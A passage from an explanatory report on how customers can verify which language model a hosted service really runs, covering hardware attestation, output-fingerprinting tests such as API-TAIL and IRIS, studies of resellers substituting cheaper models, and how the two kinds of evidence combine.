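- Those parties also need assurance that the running program matches the source, preferably through a reproducible build.

The first principle makes security reviews easier, because the program rarely has to change. But it also means that the program's measurement doesn't identify the model.

The key management service assures the model's owner that only an approved program can decrypt the weights. It doesn't solve this problem for the customer, because the owner still chooses which weights to supply. This follows from the paper's purpose of keeping prompts and weights secret. Adding a weight hash to the loader's evidence would be a modest change to the design.

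The paper treats the customer's ability to verify the program as optional. Without it, the customer's data might still be confidential, but the customer would have to trust the model's owner. For customers to fully verify the program, its code would have to be open source, because they could not check code shared only between the owner and the cloud company.

A design paper doesn't show that Anthropic runs such a service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented confidential inference. Google and Amazon sold TEEs as infrastructure but did not offer attested inference through their main model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock.

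Another survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026), supports this finding. It cited Anthropic only for its design paper. It listed NEAR AI Cloud, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes as production services and Microsoft's Azure offering as a preview. Ansari left Azure's OpenAI service out of the comparison because it largely duplicated OpenAI's own.

Ansari's survey appeared in September but relies on documents saved on 22 May, so it can't rule out a launch after that date. A company could also use TEEs internally without documenting it.

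In June, Apple announced that it would run Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud with Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security hardware. Apple would still decide which software to approve. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out that users would then have to trust hardware and firmware from more companies.

Anthropic and Google sign passages of their models' reasoning so that their own services can recognise those passages when a customer sends them back. An outsider can't use these signatures to identify the model behind a final answer.

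Ansari expects attested inference to be feasible for large providers within two to three years and says that product decisions, not missing technology, are holding it back. Ansari expects certificates for individual outputs to take five to ten years, and defines them as covering the input, the weights and the TEE together. Some small services already sign answers, which makes that estimate seem pessimistic, but none of those described here documents all three.

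### What tests of the answers find

Most customers can therefore examine only the model's answers. Researchers have built many tests that rely on those answers, and the most recent work shows why the test results need careful interpretation.

*CertClaim* (November 2026) reviews the main methods. Some compare a service's text with text from the claimed model, while others look for a fingerprint, such as a model's repeated wrong answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge. A method for AI agents checks which of several equivalent tools the model chooses.

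All these methods compare the service with the model in one reference configuration. An honest provider that changes its system prompt or sampling settings may therefore appear to have switched models. Fingerprints can also miss a real change, because a modified version of the claimed model may still resemble the original more than it resembles any other model on the list.

*API-TAIL*, from October, tries to separate honest changes from substitution by examining individual responses within a batch. It gives each response a score:

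```
score = (surprise − typical surprise at temperature T) / standard deviation
```

"Surprise" measures how unlikely the text is under the claimed model. If the provider changes the temperature or adds a system prompt, all the scores in the batch shift together. If it sends some requests to another model, those responses remain unusual at every temperature.

API-TAIL addresses a serious weakness in earlier methods. Once adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, those methods had no power to detect a 10 percent substitution in 200 requests, or about 20 answers from the wrong model. However, API-TAIL has to score the text under the claimed model, so a customer without the weights can't run it.

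*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), also from October, proposes a method for hosted models in which a trusted auditor holds secret verification material and examines only the reasoning summaries that users can see. The customer doesn't need the weights but has to trust the auditor.

Two papers from July instead test how models answer when asked to choose randomly. Language models do this badly, and each has its own biases. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their single-token answers, so each test question needs only one token of output. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) introduces IRIS, which applies random-generation challenges to gateways that might mix several models.

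IRIS includes a formula for the number of requests an auditor needs:

```
requests = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)
```

Here δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q is the chance that one of the substitute's answers can be recognised as such. Suppose Heron's provider sends 10 percent of requests to a 4-bit copy, and 30 percent of that copy's answers are recognisable. To keep the chance of a miss at 5 percent, the auditor needs about 100 requests. If the provider sends only 1 percent of requests to the copy, the auditor needs about 1,000.

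The formula estimates how long it takes to see one suspicious answer, but honest answers can look suspicious too. The researchers used a false-alarm level of about 5 percent. If that rate applied to each answer, an honest provider would produce about five suspicious answers in 100, so the auditor would have to look for a higher rate than that rather than a single suspicious answer.

The IRIS team tested the method by comparing 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a small, 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method could tell them apart with some questions but not others, and results also depended on the model. It could not distinguish small changes in sampling temperature from no change, which is useful because an auditor shouldn't accuse a provider over them.

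This is consistent with the results of Cai and colleagues, whose classifiers did no better than chance on 8-bit copies, because a 4-bit copy usually differs more from the original and the IRIS questions target a known tendency of the model. Heron's customer still has no reason to assume that either method would detect an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model.

### What researchers found at real providers

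*One Token Is Enough* summarises an earlier study in which Gao and colleagues found that a third of the Llama services they audited deviated from the reference weights. Such a deviation is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove cheating. *CertClaim* lists the study's method among those that can mistake an honest configuration change for a substitution.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (May 2026) compares the prices, speed, context lengths and compatibility of a sample of open-weight services from the last quarter of 2025. It concludes that a model's name isn't enough to describe the service a customer receives. The study did not try to identify the weights, and honest services can also differ in these ways, so its results are not evidence of substitution.

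The clearest examples of apparent deception come from *Real Money, Fake Models* (March 2026), which examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that people use to get around regional restrictions and high prices. One service claimed to sell access to GPT-5, but its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper model. Another claimed to offer GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B.

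In a third result, a service advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash but matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is harder to explain as cost-cutting. The customer still didn't receive the named model, which could ruin a scientific experiment even if the answers were better.

The researchers describe substitution as widespread among the services they audited. They sampled only unofficial resellers, so the finding is weak evidence of how often established providers substitute models. The individual matches also depend on the accuracy of the fingerprinting method, although mistaking GPT-5 for a 9-billion-parameter model would be a surprisingly large error.

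These services could also change their suppliers at any time. The researchers therefore recommend mixing small tests into normal use every day or every few thousand requests. A provider that recognised the test questions could still send them to the genuine model and use the substitute for everything else.

Mathematical proofs would avoid this problem, but they aren't ready for ordinary services. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient earlier system takes about 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as an eight-GPU server takes to process the prompt. That system's proof also covers an integer version of the model, while commercial services use other number formats. The small numerical differences between the two can grow large enough that an honest provider can't produce a valid proof.

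### Using attestation and outside tests together

Attestation and output tests can each reveal problems that the other misses. If Heron's provider forged a quote and served a small model from another family, every hash in the record could match while an output test showed a clear difference. If the provider served an 8-bit copy from disk, an output test might not detect it, but genuine attestation evidence with a weight hash would.

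The table shows how a customer of an open model might interpret the combinations:

| Hardware evidence with a weight hash | Output test | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | No difference | The named model, or a close copy behind forged evidence |
| Passes | Clear difference | Different settings, weights converted while loading, or forged evidence |
| Missing | No difference | The named model, or a copy too similar for the test to detect |
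| Missing | Clear difference | Another model, or honest changes to the configuration |

An attested service can also improve the output test. An auditor could run Heron on a machine with verified weights and known settings, collect sample answers, and use them as the reference for testing other hosts. If a host disclosed its system prompt and sampling settings, the auditor could copy them and avoid many of the false alarms that *CertClaim* describes.

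This doesn't work as well if Heron is closed, because its developer supplies both the reference answers and the weight hash. A customer could compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, which might expose a dishonest reseller. But if that service also ran the 8-bit copy, the test would show no difference.
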